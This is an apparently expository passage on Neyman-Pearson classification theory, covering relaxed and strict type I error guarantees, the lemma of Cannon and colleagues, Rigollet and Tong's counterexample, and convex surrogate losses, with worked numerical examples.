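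For the test that should miss 5% of cancers on average, Huang lowered the threshold from 2.290 to 2.259, so the test classifies more women as ill. The estimates are still imprecise because there were so few patients. The lower 95% confidence bound for the sensitivity is 88.4%, so the test might miss more than one cancer in nine. The test clears an estimated 37.6% of healthy women, with a lower bound of 27.4%.

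Patrício and colleagues reported much better results from the same four measurements, with a sensitivity of 82% to 88% and a specificity of 85% to 90%. Much of the difference may come from their nonlinear classifier (a support vector machine) and from accepting more missed cancers. But they also appear to have chosen each cut-off to maximize the sum of sensitivity and specificity on the test data. Each test set held only 19 patients and 16 healthy women, so choosing the cut-off this way could have inflated these results too.

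### The sense in which no learner can guarantee the limit

Huang remarks that no consistent classifier, meaning one that converges to the best rule as the data grow, can guarantee meeting the limit in finite samples. With continuous markers, the best rule normally has a type I error of exactly α, the limit, so the true error of a consistent classifier must approach α. At any finite sample size, that error still varies from sample to sample, and for some samples it exceeds α.

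The guarantee here is certain control, version (a). If nothing is known about class 0, no learner that ever flags a case can provide it, whether or not the learner is consistent. This follows from the argument after the invoice example.

A consistent learner can still achieve control in probability, version (b), under Huang's conditions, which require smooth distributions near the threshold. It can target an error below α by a margin that shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/2), such as n^(−1/4). Its true error then still converges to α, and the chance of exceeding α falls towards zero but stays positive at every sample size. Until the margin is small, it raises the learner's type II error.

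## Guarantees that allow a small excess over the limit

The earliest theory of Neyman-Pearson learning aimed at relaxed control, version (d), under which the true type I error stays below α + ε0 with high probability. Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave the first analysis in a 2002 technical report, *Learning with the Neyman-Pearson and min-max criteria*. Scott and Nowak, who built on that report, recount its method. Write R̂0(h) and R̂1(h) for the two sample errors of a classifier h. The learner fixes a class H of classifiers and a slack ε0, then picks the classifier ĥ that solves

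minimise R̂1(h) over all h in H with R̂0(h) ≤ α + ε0/2.

This is ERM with a sample limit looser than α, even though the true error can already exceed α when the sample limit is α. The limit is loosened further because of the type II error, as the proof shows.

### The lemma of Cannon and colleagues

Let h* be the best classifier in H at limit α. Suppose that the sample errors of every classifier h in H are close to the true ones:

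|R̂0(h) − R0(h)| ≤ ε0/2 and |R̂1(h) − R1(h)| ≤ ε1/2.

The lemma states that the learned classifier then satisfies

R0(ĥ) ≤ α + ε0 and R1(ĥ) ≤ R1(h*) + ε1.

The proof takes four steps.

1. The learner chose ĥ from the rules that meet the sample limit, so R̂0(ĥ) ≤ α + ε0/2. The true error is at most ε0/2 higher, which gives R0(ĥ) ≤ α + ε0.
2. The best rule h* has a true type I error of at most α, and its sample error is at most ε0/2 higher. So R̂0(h*) ≤ α + ε0/2, and h* meets the sample limit too.
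3. Among the rules that meet the sample limit, ĥ has the lowest sample type II error. So R̂1(ĥ) ≤ R̂1(h*).
4. Replacing each sample error in step 3 by the true one costs at most ε1/2. So R1(ĥ) ≤ R̂1(ĥ) + ε1/2 ≤ R̂1(h*) + ε1/2 ≤ R1(h*) + ε1.

Steps 1 and 4 apply the assumption to ĥ itself, which is why it has to cover the whole class.

Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, express the part about type I error as a chain of nested sets. Every rule with true error at most α has sample error at most α + ε0/2, and every rule within that sample limit has true error at most α + ε0.

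Only Step 2 needs the looser limit. If the sample limit were α, the lemma's assumptions would guarantee that a rule is among the candidates only if its true error is at most α − ε0/2. The best rule usually has a true error of α, so its sample error exceeds α in about half of all samples, and the learner must then choose another rule.

How much this matters depends on which other rules the class contains. For the coarse test from earlier, which returns low, medium or high, the best rule under a limit of 0.10 flags medium and high results. It has a type I error of exactly 0.10 and detects 70% of class 1. With 1,000 class 0 cases and a sample limit of 0.10, this rule fails the check 47% of the time, and the learner falls back on flagging only the high results, which detects 40%, compared with 30% for flagging only the medium results. A slack of 0.04 raises the sample limit to 0.12, and the best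 rule then fails only about 2% of the time. In this example the slack doesn't push the true type I error above 0.10, because no rule has a true error between 0.10 and 0.14.

### How much data a given slack requires

The lemma involves no probability. To turn it into a guarantee, one bounds the chance that some classifier's sample error strays too far, separately for each class of data, and adds the two chances. For a class of VC dimension V, and with the numbers of cases n0 and n1 fixed in advance, Cannon and colleagues showed that at least one of the lemma's two conclusions fails with probability at most

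8·n0^V·exp(−n0·ε0²/128) + 8·n1^V·exp(−n1·ε1²/128).

Scott and Nowak turn this around. They fix failure probabilities δ0 and δ1 and solve for the slack that the data can support, using j = 0 or 1 for the class:

εj = √(128·(V·log nj + log(8/δj)) / nj).

For a finite class of |H| classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality and a sum over the candidates give a smaller value:

εj = √(2·(log|H| + log(2/δj)) / nj).

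In both cases the two conclusions of the lemma hold together with probability at least 1 − δ0 − δ1.

Solving for the slack also avoids a problem with the class counts, which a researcher who collects cases as they come does not know beforehand. Cannon and colleagues kept ε0 fixed and had to allow for unlucky counts, which made their bound much weaker and dependent on the unknown class frequencies. Scott and Nowak noticed that the lemma still works if the slack depends on the sample, so they let ε0 depend on the observed n0. For each possible n0, the guarantee fails with probability at most δ0, so the overall probability of failure is also at most δ0. The sample limit α + ε0/2 then tightens as n0 grows.

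Their example allows a slack of 0.2 on both errors, with a failure probability of 0.1 for each, for a class of VC dimension 1 and equally common classes. The old bound requires 2,887,079 cases in total and the new one 97,104. The gap widens when one class is rare. If class 1 makes up 1% of cases, the new bound requires about 4.9 million cases and the old one about ten billion.

Even 97,104 cases is a lot for such a weak guarantee. With a limit of 0.05, a slack of 0.2 allows a true type I error of 0.25, and the guarantee may fail in a fifth of samples. A computer stores a cut-off to limited precision, so the class can be treated as finite. If it contains 2^16 = 65,536 different rules, the finite bound needs only 1,409 cases.

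An even sharper inequality holds for cut-offs on a single marker. The chance that any cut-off's sample error differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2·nj·ε²), with no extra factor for searching over cut-offs. This reduces the requirement in the example to 300 cases, 150 from each class. The lemma works with any bound that holds for all the classifiers being considered at once, so each improvement in the bound directly improves the guarantee. The table gives the slack ε0 under all three bounds, with δ0 = 0.1.

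| Class 0 cases | VC dimension 1 | 65,536 rules | Cut-offs on one marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.168 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 0.417 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 0.143 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The first entry exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. By comparison, the sample error of a single fixed rule with a true error of 0.05 has a standard deviation of only 0.007 on 1,000 cases. The VC bound is so much larger partly because its proof uses loose constants.

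A loose bound does more harm here than in ordinary classification, where ERM does not use the bound and so picks the same classifier however loose it is. In this method the slack is added to the sample limit, and the learner uses the extra room to catch more of class 1. Suppose a user applies the method to the blood marker with 65,536 possible cut-offs, a limit of 0.05 and 1,000 class 0 cases. The sample limit becomes 0.05 + 0.084 = 0.134. The learner will lower the cut-off until it flags about 13.4% of class 0 in the sample, and the true type I error will be close to that, at 2.7 times the limit. The resulting rule will miss only about 19% of class 1, compared with 36% for the best rule within the limit, but the user asked for a type I error of at most 5%. With a single marker, then, about half of the excess that the guarantee allows is a systematic overrun, and only the other half is a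 margin for an unlucky sample.

### Bounding the average error

Scott and Nowak also derive a guarantee of version (c), control in expectation. Even if R0 were 1 in every sample where the relaxed guarantee fails, its average over samples would be at most

α + ε0 + δ0.

The user can choose δ0. A smaller δ0 reduces the last term but raises ε0, so an intermediate value is best. In the paper's example, with 256 rules and 1,000 class 0 cases, the smallest value of ε0 + δ0 is 0.157, at a δ0 of roughly 0.007. A user who wants an average type I error of at most 0.2 would therefore set α to 0.2 − 0.157 = 0.043.

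The method still adds half the slack, though, so the sample limit is about 0.118 rather than 0.043. For a cut-off on one marker, the average true error would also be close to 0.118, so the guarantee of 0.2 holds by a wide margin.

With 1,000 cases, this approach cannot guarantee an average below 0.157. Guaranteeing an average of 0.05 takes about 11,000 class 0 cases, and even then the user would have to set α to 0.

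### Letting the class of classifiers grow

All of these guarantees compare ĥ with the best rule in H, which may be far worse than the best of all rules. Structural risk minimisation, a method that Vladimir Vapnik introduced for ordinary classification, deals with this by searching through a series of richer and richer classes H1, H2, H3 and so on. Scott and Nowak adapt it as follows:

1. In each class Hk, up to some largest class HK, run the method of Cannon and colleagues with a slack ε0(k) suited to that class. This gives one candidate per class.
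2. Choose the candidate with the lowest value of R̂1 + ε1(k)/2.

The second term penalises rich classes, whose sample errors are less reliable. The k-th class gets a failure probability of δj/2^k so that the guarantees hold for all classes at once. These probabilities add up to at most δj, and dividing δj this way increases the slack only slightly.

With probability at least 1 − δ0 − δ1, the chosen classifier's type II error exceeds that of the best of all rules by no more than the smallest value, over k, of

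ε1(k) + (type II error of the best rule in Hk at limit α − type II error of the best of all rules).

The first term is the estimation error, which grows with k. The bracket is the approximation error, which shrinks as k grows if the classes are nested. The learner does about as well as someone who knew in advance which class balances the two errors.

The guarantee for type I error is cruder. It is R0 ≤ α + ε0(K), where ε0(K) is the slack for the largest class searched. Scott and Nowak suggest that no better guarantee is available because type I error has no approximation term to balance against the noise.

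The method can be applied to histogram classifiers, which divide a square into k × k equal cells and flag any set of them. There are 2^(k²) such classifiers. To find the best one, the learner picks cells that contain as many class 1 cases as possible without exceeding a limit on class 0 cases. This is the knapsack problem from computer science, and Scott and Nowak solve it exactly by going through the cells one at a time and recording the best choice for each possible number of class 0 cases.

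With 10,000 class 0 cases, a limit of 0.05 and δ0 = 0.1, the slack is 0.058 for 16 cells, 0.126 for 100 cells and 0.243 for 400 cells. The sample limits are therefore 7.9%, 11.3% and 17.1%. Finer histograms are allowed to flag more of class 0, and they will look better at detection for that reason alone. The penalty in step 2 covers only the noise in the class 1 data. With 10,000 class 1 cases as well, it rises by 3.4 percentage points from 16 cells to 100. On a trade-off curve like the blood marker's, raising the limit from 7.9% to 11.3% increases detection by 6.3 points, which is more than the rise in the penalty, even if the finer cells are of no use.

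Scott later proposed a rule that penalises this. It minimises the same quantity plus a second penalty, which is ε0(k)/α for the score described earlier. With α = 0.05, this penalty rises by 0.068/0.05, or about 1.4, between 16 and 100 cells. Type II error can't fall by more than 1, so the rule could never select the finer histogram with these data.

### Consistency and the speed of learning

Structural risk minimisation can reach the best of all rules in the end. Scott and Nowak prove that, for every distribution of the data, the type II error converges to that of the best of all rules with probability 1, while any excess of the type I error over α vanishes. The theorem has three main conditions:

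- The series of classes must be rich enough that rules within the limit come arbitrarily close to the best of all rules.
- The largest class searched must keep growing with the number of cases n, but slowly. Its VC dimension has to grow more slowly than n/log n, or, for finite classes, the logarithm of its size more slowly than n.
- The failure probabilities must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum over all n, but not exponentially fast. A choice of 1/n² will do.

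The third condition means that the guarantee holds for every sample size beyond some point. The second condition makes the slack as small as one likes when the sample is large enough. For histograms in d dimensions, the second condition requires the number of cells, K^d, to grow more slowly than n.

The theorem does not give a sufficient sample size. No theorem that covers every distribution could, because for any learning method there are distributions on which ordinary classification converges arbitrarily slowly. Scott and Nowak show that the same is true of Neyman-Pearson learning. The classifier with the lowest overall error has some type I error rate. A method that converged quickly at every limit would converge quickly with the limit set to that rate, so it would also converge quickly in ordinary classification.

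Guaranteeing a speed of convergence therefore requires assumptions about the data. Scott and Nowak assume that the d measurements lie between 0 and 1, that the density of class 1 is bounded, and that the boundary of the best rule's flagged region is not too jagged. If one cuts the space into m^d small cubes, the boundary may pass through at most a constant times m^(d−1) of them, as a smooth surface would.

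Their classifiers are dyadic decision trees. Such a tree cuts the space in half along one measurement, can keep halving the resulting boxes along any measurement, and then flags some of the final boxes. It can use boxes of side 1/m along the boundary and larger ones elsewhere, so it needs only about m^(d−1) boxes rather than m^d.

The speed comes from balancing two errors. To stay within the limit, the tree leaves every box on the boundary unflagged. There are about m^(d−1) of them, each containing a share of class 1 of about m^(−d), so this loses about 1/m of detection. The slack for trees with m^(d−1) boxes is about √(m^(d−1)/n). The two are equal when m = n^(1/(d+1)), and both errors then come within about

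n^(−1/(d+1))

of their targets on average. With two measurements, halving the excess takes 8 times as much data. With nine, it takes 1,024 times as much.

This is slightly slower than the best possible speed of convergence for such distributions, which is n^(−1/d) up to logarithmic factors. A different penalty that favours trees with small boxes in some places and large boxes in others attains the best speed. Computing time is a tighter restriction in practice, because the exact algorithm for general dyadic trees becomes infeasible at about 15 measurements. A version that cuts along the measurements in a fixed rotation avoids this problem and keeps the same speed of convergence.

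### Is the slack acceptable?

Zhao and colleagues criticize this whole line of work because its methods guarantee only a relaxed upper bound on the type I error, so a user who sets a limit of 5% may get a classifier that exceeds it. Huang goes further and writes that the guarantees have "limited practical relevance" and that the computational problems remain unsolved. The criticism about computation is fair for linear classifiers, which are Huang's subject, but exact algorithms exist for histograms and dyadic trees.

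The usual reply is that the slack shrinks as class 0 data accumulate. Kalan and Kpotufe define the problem so that the user chooses a slack and a failure probability, and the learner receives enough class 0 cases to achieve them. They note that class 0 is often the plentiful class, such as people without the disease. In their setting, the worst case is about as hard with the slack as without it, because they still compare the type II error with that of the best rule at α, not at α + ε0, and for some distributions the two limits allow exactly the same rules.

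Whether a small excess is acceptable depends on its size relative to the limit. Suppose a mail provider has 100 million regular messages and uses a linear filter on 100 word counts, which has 101 adjustable numbers and a VC dimension of 101. At δ0 = 0.1, the VC bound gives a slack of 0.049, which nearly doubles a 5% limit. If the filter stores each number in 16 bits, the bound for finite classes gives a slack of 0.005, and few users would object to a guarantee of 5.5%.

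In the breast cancer data, by contrast, the protected class has 64 patients. Even with only 256 candidate rules, the slack is 0.52, so a clinic that asked to miss at most 5% of cancers would be guaranteed only to miss at most 57%. That guarantee is useless to the clinic, and it can't wait for the slack to shrink, because that would require data from more patients with cancer.

Someone who needs to meet the limit α itself can run the method at α − ε0, provided the slack ε0 is smaller than α. With 65,536 rules and α = 0.05, getting the slack below α takes more than 11,000 class 0 cases, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 282,000. The lemma doesn't bound how much the stricter limit reduces detection.

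## A case where keeping the limit exactly rules out a near-best classifier

Running the method of Cannon and colleagues at α − ε0, with a sample limit of α − ε0/2, gives control in probability, version (b), for any distribution of the data. How much detection is lost by doing this remains an open question.

Rigollet and Tong quote a remark by Cannon and colleagues that, with a sample limit below α, "it seems unlikely that we can control the estimation error" (the excess type II error) in a way that works for every distribution. Cannon and colleagues did not justify the remark.

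The cost arises because the best rule h* usually fails the stricter check, and only the rules with a true error of at most α − ε0 are sure to pass. Write β(a) for the height of the trade-off curve at limit a. The other steps in the proof of the lemma then give

R1(ĥ) − β(α) ≤ [β(α − ε0) − β(α)] + ε1.

The bracket is the detection lost by using the stricter limit. For the blood marker at α = 0.05, with the sharp bound for cut-offs and δ0 = 0.1, this loss is 12 percentage points with 10,000 class 0 cases, 3 points with 100,000 and 0.9 points with a million. The remedy works here because a slightly lower limit reduces detection only slightly, but Rigollet and Tong found a case where it doesn't work.

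### Two rules on an interval

In the example, each case is a number x between 0 and 1, and both classes have the uniform distribution. One of the two base rules never flags a case, and the other flags every x up to α. The learner may also combine them in a weighted vote. Each rule contributes 1 if it flags the case and −1 if it doesn't, and the vote flags the case if the weighted sum is at least 0.

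The infinitely many votes give only two classifiers, the never-flag rule and the rule that flags [0, α] (the interval rule). Above α, both rules contribute −1, so no vote flags anything there. On [0, α], a vote with weight λ on the never-flag rule sums to 1 − 2λ, so it flags everything there if λ is at most one half and nothing otherwise.

| Classifier | R0 | R1, class 1 uniform on [0, 1] | R1, all of class 1 inside [0, α] |
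|---|---|---|---|
| Never-flag rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interval rule | α | 1 − α | 0 |

The interval rule keeps the limit and has the lower type II error, so it is the target. But if the user lowers the limit, even by a billionth, only the never-flag rule remains, and the excess type II error is 1 − (1 − α) = α. Someone who knew both distributions and solved the problem at the lower limit would have the same excess error, so sampling noise is not the cause. Rigollet and Tong conclude that the stricter limit itself causes the problem.

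They also prove a version for limits on the sample type I error. For the interval rule, this error is the share of class 0 cases in the sample that fall in [0, α]. Whenever that share is α or more, the interval rule fails every sample limit below α, and the learner has only the never-flag rule left. For α up to 1/2, they show that this happens with probability at least the smaller of α and 1/4 at every sample size. The true probability is often much higher. For example, it is 52% with α = 0.05 and 1,000 class 0 cases.

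A sample limit strict enough to guarantee version (b) rejects the interval rule even more often. With 1,000 class 0 cases and δ = 0.05, the learner can accept the rule only if it flags at most 38 of them. A limit of 39 would be too loose, because a rule with a true error just above 0.05 flags 39 or fewer about 6% of the time, which is more than δ allows. In Rigollet and Tong's population, the interval rule meets the limit of 38 in only 4.4% of samples.

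The excess type II error is only 0.05 because the two classes have the same distribution, so no classifier can beat random guessing and the interval rule detects only 5% of class 1. The last column of the table shows the case where all of class 1 lies inside [0, α] and class 0 stays uniform. The interval rule then detects all of class 1 and the never-flag rule still detects none of it, so lowering the limit by a billionth raises the excess type II error from 0 to 1.

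### Jumps in the trade-off curve

In both versions of the example, the trade-off curve stays at 1 for every limit below α and drops at α. The blood marker's curve has no such jump. Its slope at 0.05 is about 3.6, so lowering the limit by 0.001 reduces detection by about 0.36 percentage points, and lowering the limit by a smaller amount reduces detection by less.

As the data grow, ε0 and ε1 shrink to zero, and the bound on R1(ĥ) − β(α) shrinks to the height of the jump at α. If there is no jump, the stricter sample limit leaves R1(ĥ) no higher than β(α) in the long run.

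Coarse measurements often produce jumps in the best detection rate. For the test that returns low, medium or high, that rate falls from 70% to 40% as soon as the limit drops below 0.10.

Rigollet and Tong believe that similar counterexamples exist for more than two base rules, though they don't construct one. Some can be built from histograms, at least when rules can't be combined by weighted vote. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly over k cells and class 1 is spread evenly over αk of those cells. The best rule flags exactly the cells that contain class 1, so its type I error is α and its type II error is zero. Any rule with a type I error below α must leave out at least one of these cells, and so misses at least 1/(αk) of class 1. For α = 0.05, the minimum increases in type II error are as follows.

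| Cells | Share of class 0 in each cell | Cells the limit allows | Class 1 lost below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 20% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 20 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 100 | 1% |

Finer cells reduce the jump, but they also make the class richer, so the learner needs more data before its sample errors are reliable.

### From one method to every learner

Rigollet and Tong's proposition concerns classifiers whose true or sample type I error is strictly below α. It does not apply to a learner that always returns the interval rule. In their population, that learner meets the limit with a type I error of exactly α and has no excess type II error.

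Later papers state the result more broadly. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) describes it, "loosely speaking", as showing that ERM can't guarantee a vanishing excess type II error if the type I error must stay within α with high probability. Zhao and colleagues repeat this without the qualification. The broader statement is true, and it also applies to learners other than ERM, but it needs a further argument. That argument has to compare populations, because the learner that always returns the interval rule does well in one population and breaks the limit in others.

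Take any learner that chooses between the two classifiers and keeps the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the two distributions are.

1. Change the population slightly by moving a share γ of class 0 from outside [0, α] to inside it. The interval rule now has a type I error of α + γ, which breaks the limit. The learner may therefore return it with probability at most δ.
2. Draw a sample from the original population, then turn it into a sample from the changed one by moving each class 0 case into [0, α] with an overall probability of γ. The two samples are identical with probability at least 1 − n0·γ. The class 1 data are the same in both.
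3. The learner behaves the same way when it gets the same sample. In the original population, it therefore returns the interval rule with probability at most δ + n0·γ.
4. Step 3 holds for every positive γ, while the probability that it bounds doesn't depend on γ. With n0 fixed, letting γ shrink to zero leaves a bound of δ.

So in the original population the learner returns the never-flag rule with probability at least 1 − δ, at every sample size. If class 1 lies inside [0, α], that rule has an excess type II error of 1. Even a million class 0 cases don't change this, because a γ of one in a billion changes the sample with probability at most 0.1%.

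Before the learner returns the interval rule, it must in effect run a hypothesis test to rule out a type I error above α, and it may wrongly rule this out with probability at most δ. When the true error is exactly α, the probability that the learner correctly rules out a larger error is also at most δ. Class 1 data are irrelevant to this test. The same argument applies to the coarse test and the histograms, where a single classifier accounts for the whole jump.

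If the learner knew the distribution of class 0, it could return the interval rule with no excess. Kalan and Kpotufe call the setting with an exact limit and only a sample from class 0 "less-studied", and note that their lower bounds for a known class 0 also apply to it. Those bounds shrink as class 1 data accumulate, but the excess in the two-rule example does not shrink.

Rigollet and Tong see the same difficulty in chance-constrained optimisation, where an engineer looks for the cheapest design that fails with probability at most α. Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach draws random conditions and requires the design to work under all of them. With enough draws, the design is highly likely to meet the limit α. Calafiore and Campi did not bound how much more it costs than the best design, and given the counterexample, Rigollet and Tong think it very unlikely that anyone can control this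 extra cost well.

In the conference version of the paper, *Neyman-Pearson classification under a strict constraint* (2011), Rigollet and Tong say their method produces a classifier that keeps the limit and has a probability of type II error close to the minimum possible. In the journal version, they claim this only for a convex substitute for the error. For the true errors, they believe that the extra type II error caused by caution is unavoidable.

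### What the result depends on

The argument for every learner uses four premises:

- A classifier always gives the same answer for the same x.
- No classifier with a type I error slightly below α detects nearly as much as the best one.
- The learner guarantees control in probability for all distributions.
- The best classifier has a type I error of exactly α.

The jump disappears if the classifier can randomise its decision on each case. A classifier that flags each case in [0, α] with probability 0.9 has a type I error of 0.045 at α = 0.05 and detects 90% of what the interval rule detects. Randomising only once, to choose which of the two rules to return, does not help a learner, because the argument already limits the probability of returning the interval rule. Convex losses also remove the jump, but in a different way.

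Enlarging the set of allowed rules can also help. Suppose the learner may use any rule of the form "flag every x up to c". At α = 0.05 it can choose c = 0.049 instead of 0.05. This lowers the detection rate by 0.1 percentage points if class 1 is uniform on [0, 1], and by 2 points if it is uniform on [0, 0.05].

But a rich class of classifiers doesn't prevent every jump, because class 0 may have a gap. Suppose 95% of class 0 has a marker value below 1 and 5% has a value above 2, with nothing in between, while half of class 1 lies between 1 and 2 and half above 2. At a limit of 0.05, a cut-off of 1 detects all of class 1. Any cut-off with a type I error below 0.05 lies above 2 and detects at most half. The curve therefore jumps by 50 percentage points, even though the learner can use every cut-off. Moving a little of class 0 from below 1 to above 2 would put every cut-off up to 2 over the limit,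 so no learner with the guarantee can avoid the loss.

Zhao and colleagues handle gaps by assuming what they call the detection condition, which requires a minimum share of class 0 cases to have a likelihood ratio just above the best threshold. They argue that without it a learner can't tell apart the thresholds in the empty range, so it may choose one that is too high and miss the class 1 cases in that range. With the exact likelihood ratio there are no such cases, because class 0 has zero probability in the gap and, where the ratio is at most C, class 1 has at most C times the probability of class 0. The marker example works only because the marker ranks cases differently from the ratio. Values between 1 and 2 never occur in class 0, so the lemma's rule would flag them first. But a learner that has to estimate the ratio can make the same mistake, so the concern is still practical.

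Because the guarantee must hold for all distributions, the learner has to allow for populations with a tiny γ. If the user knew that [0, 0.05] held either at most 5% of class 0 or at least 10%, about 300 class 0 cases would be enough to tell which, with a 5% chance of error either way, but few users know anything like that. Assuming smooth densities doesn't help with the two-rule class, since a slight, smooth rise in the class 0 density over [0, α] is enough to break the limit.

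Tong restricts the distributions but doesn't limit the learner to a fixed class of classifiers. The learner estimates the two densities and flags cases whose estimated likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Tong assumes, among other things, that the densities are smooth and that only a small share of class 0 has a likelihood ratio close to the best threshold (the margin assumption). The margin assumption excludes both versions of the counterexample, because their likelihood ratio is constant over the whole of [0, α]. Tong's classifier achieves what ERM can't, but Tong warns that the comparison is unfair because the two approaches rest on different assumptions.

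The result also depends on the kind of guarantee. Under a relaxed guarantee, version (d), a learner may return the interval rule even if γ is positive, as long as γ is no larger than the slack. The argument also fails for control in expectation, version (c), even without slack. For example, a learner could return the interval rule whenever at most 60 of 1,000 class 0 cases fall in [0, 0.05], and otherwise never flag. Its average type I error, which is the interval rule's true error times the probability of returning that rule, is at most about 4.7% in every population, because the samples in which it never flags offset those in which it exceeds the limit. In Rigollet and Tong's population, it returns the interval rule 93% of the time, compared with 4.4% under version (b). But in populations where the interval rule's true error is 5.1%, it breaks the limit in about 91% of samples.

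The remaining premise is that the best classifier has a type I error of exactly α. Scott and Nowak also assume this for convenience, which is harmless in their case because they allow slack. Exact equality seems unlikely, but a rule close to the limit causes nearly as much trouble. Suppose the limit is 5% and [0, α] holds 4.5% of class 0. The interval rule is then within the limit, but with 1,000 class 0 cases it flags 38 or fewer in only 16% of samples. In the other 84%, the learner has to return the never-flag rule.

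The table gives the approximate number of class 0 cases needed to certify a single rule, fixed in advance, at a limit of 0.05 with δ = 0.05.

| True type I error | Cases for an even chance | Cases for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 320 | 830 |
| 0.04 | 1,300 | 3,700 |
| 0.045 | 5,100 | 15,600 |
| 0.049 | 129,000 | 403,000 |
| 0.0499 | 13 million | 41 million |
| 0.05 | impossible | impossible |

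Halving a rule's distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to certify it. Enough data will certify any one rule within the limit, but no single sample size is enough for all such rules. A user who doesn't know how close the best rule is to the limit therefore can't work out in advance how many cases to collect.

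## Convex losses and randomised classifiers

In the two-rule counterexample, the trade-off curve drops abruptly at exactly the limit α. A convex curve can't do that if some rule in the class lies strictly inside the limit. We can get a convex curve either by replacing the errors with a convex loss or by letting the classifier decide some cases at random.

### Why a stricter limit costs little on a convex curve

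Let β(a) again be the height of the trade-off curve at limit a, and suppose some rule has a type I error of at most α − ν0. Tightening the limit from α to α − ν, with ν smaller than ν0, moves it a fraction ν/ν0 of the way towards α − ν0. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so

β(α − ν) − β(α) ≤ (ν/ν0)·[β(α − ν0) − β(α)].

The bracket is at most 1, so the extra type II error is at most ν/ν0 and vanishes as ν shrinks to zero. If the class contains the never-flag rule, ν0 can be as large as α. For the blood marker at α = 0.05, tightening the limit by 0.01 then lowers the 63.9% detection rate by at most a fifth of its value, or 12.8 percentage points. The actual drop is 4.1 points, because the curve lies well below the line.

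### Rigollet and Tong's convex program

Rigollet and Tong start from M base rules, each of which gives every case a score between −1 and 1. The learner chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and flags a case if its weighted average score h(x) is at least 0. The true type I error counts each class 0 case as 1 if h(x) ≥ 0 and as 0 otherwise. The jump from 0 to 1 at h(x) = 0 makes the problem non-convex.

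A surrogate φ, which is convex, continuous and non-decreasing with φ(0) = 1, replaces the 0-1 loss. The surrogate type I error S0(h) is the average of φ(h(x)) over class 0, and the surrogate type II error S1(h) is the average of φ(−h(x)) over class 1. Since φ(h(x)) is at least 1 for every flagged case, S0(h) is never below the true type I error R0(h). The best-known surrogate is the hinge loss, φ(z) = 1 + z for z ≥ −1.

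The trade-off curve for the surrogate errors is convex. If we average the weights of the best votes at two limits, each surrogate error of the new vote is at most the average of that error for the original two, because the score is linear in the weights and φ is convex. The new vote therefore meets the average of the two limits, so the curve there is no higher than the average of its heights at the original limits.

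The learner then solves

minimise Ŝ1(h) over all votes h with Ŝ0(h) ≤ α − κ/√n0,

where the hats mark averages over the sample, κ = 4√2·L·√log(2M/δ), and L is the steepest slope of φ. The proof that this controls both errors takes four steps.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every vote's sample value Ŝ0 is within κ/√n0 of its true value S0. Any vote that passes the sample limit then has R0 ≤ S0 ≤ α.
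2. In the same samples, every vote with S0 ≤ α − 2κ/√n0 passes. The learner can therefore choose the best vote at that stricter limit.
3. By convexity, the stricter limit raises the best S1 only slightly. Rigollet and Tong bound the rise by φ(1)·ν/(ν0 − ν), with ν = 2κ/√n0. (The straight-line argument gives φ(1)·ν/ν0, which is a little smaller.)
4. Noise in the class 1 data adds at most 2κ/√n1, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

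Let ν0 be the difference between α and the lowest S0 that any vote attains. If n0 is at least (4κ/ν0)², then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the classifier keeps the limit α, and its surrogate type II error exceeds the best one at surrogate limit α by at most

4φ(1)κ/(ν0√n0) + 2κ/√n1.

This is control in probability, version (b), with an excess that shrinks to zero for every distribution, although the excess is in surrogate loss.

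With M = 100 rules including never-flag, δ = 0.05, α = 0.1 and the hinge loss, L = 1, κ = 16.3 and ν0 = 0.1, so the theorem requires about 425,000 class 0 cases. With fewer than about 26,500, the sample limit is negative and no vote can meet it. Even at 425,000, the first term of the bound equals 2, the largest value the surrogate error can take, so the theorem does not yet guarantee anything about detection. Reducing that term to 0.1 requires 170 million class 0 cases.

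Much of this is due to looseness in the proof. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the 100 rules gives κ = 4.07 for the hinge loss, which reduces all of these sample sizes by a factor of 16.

Whether a limit can be met also depends on the surrogate. Rigollet and Tong list the logit loss, log2(1 + e^z), and the exponential loss, e^z, as common alternatives. A unanimous vote not to flag a case gives a score of −1, where the logit loss is 0.45 and the exponential loss is 0.37. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so these are the smallest possible losses, and no vote can meet a limit of 0.1 under either function.

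### What the surrogate costs

Suppose each base rule scores every case either 1 (flag) or −1, and let w be the total weight of the rules that flag a given case. The case's weighted score is 2w − 1, so its hinge loss is 2w if it belongs to class 0 and 2(1 − w) if it belongs to class 1. A randomised classifier that picks one base rule for each case, with probabilities equal to the weights, misclassifies the case with probability w or 1 − w respectively. Averaged over cases, the surrogate errors under the hinge loss are therefore exactly twice this classifier's errors.

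The program therefore searches for the best lottery with a type I error of at most α/2, then replaces it with a majority vote. The vote flags a case only if w is at least one half, so its type I error is at most twice the lottery's. The factor of 2 keeps the vote's type I error within α in the worst case, but it is often unnecessary. The best lottery needs at most two rules, because a linear program with one limit always has a solution of that kind. A vote between two rules gives the same result as the rule with more weight, unless the weights are equal.

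Suppose the base rules for the blood marker are never-flag and 99 closely spaced cut-offs. At α = 0.1, the program's solution approaches a cut-off with a true type I error of about 0.05 as the sample grows. That cut-off detects 64% of class 1, while the best test with type I error at most 0.1 detects 76%, and more data does not close this gap. With 425,000 class 0 cases, the margin κ/√n0 lowers detection further, to about 59%.

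Lowering the surrogate limit raises the true type II error much more in the two-rule counterexample. If all of class 1 lies inside [0, α] and the never-flag rule has weight λ, then S0 = 2α(1 − λ) and S1 = 2λ. At surrogate limit α, the best weight is one half, which is just low enough for the vote to flag the interval. With α = 0.05, lowering the limit by 0.01 raises λ to 0.6. The surrogate type II error rises continuously from 1 to 1.2, but the vote no longer flags anything, so the true type II error still jumps from 0 to 1.

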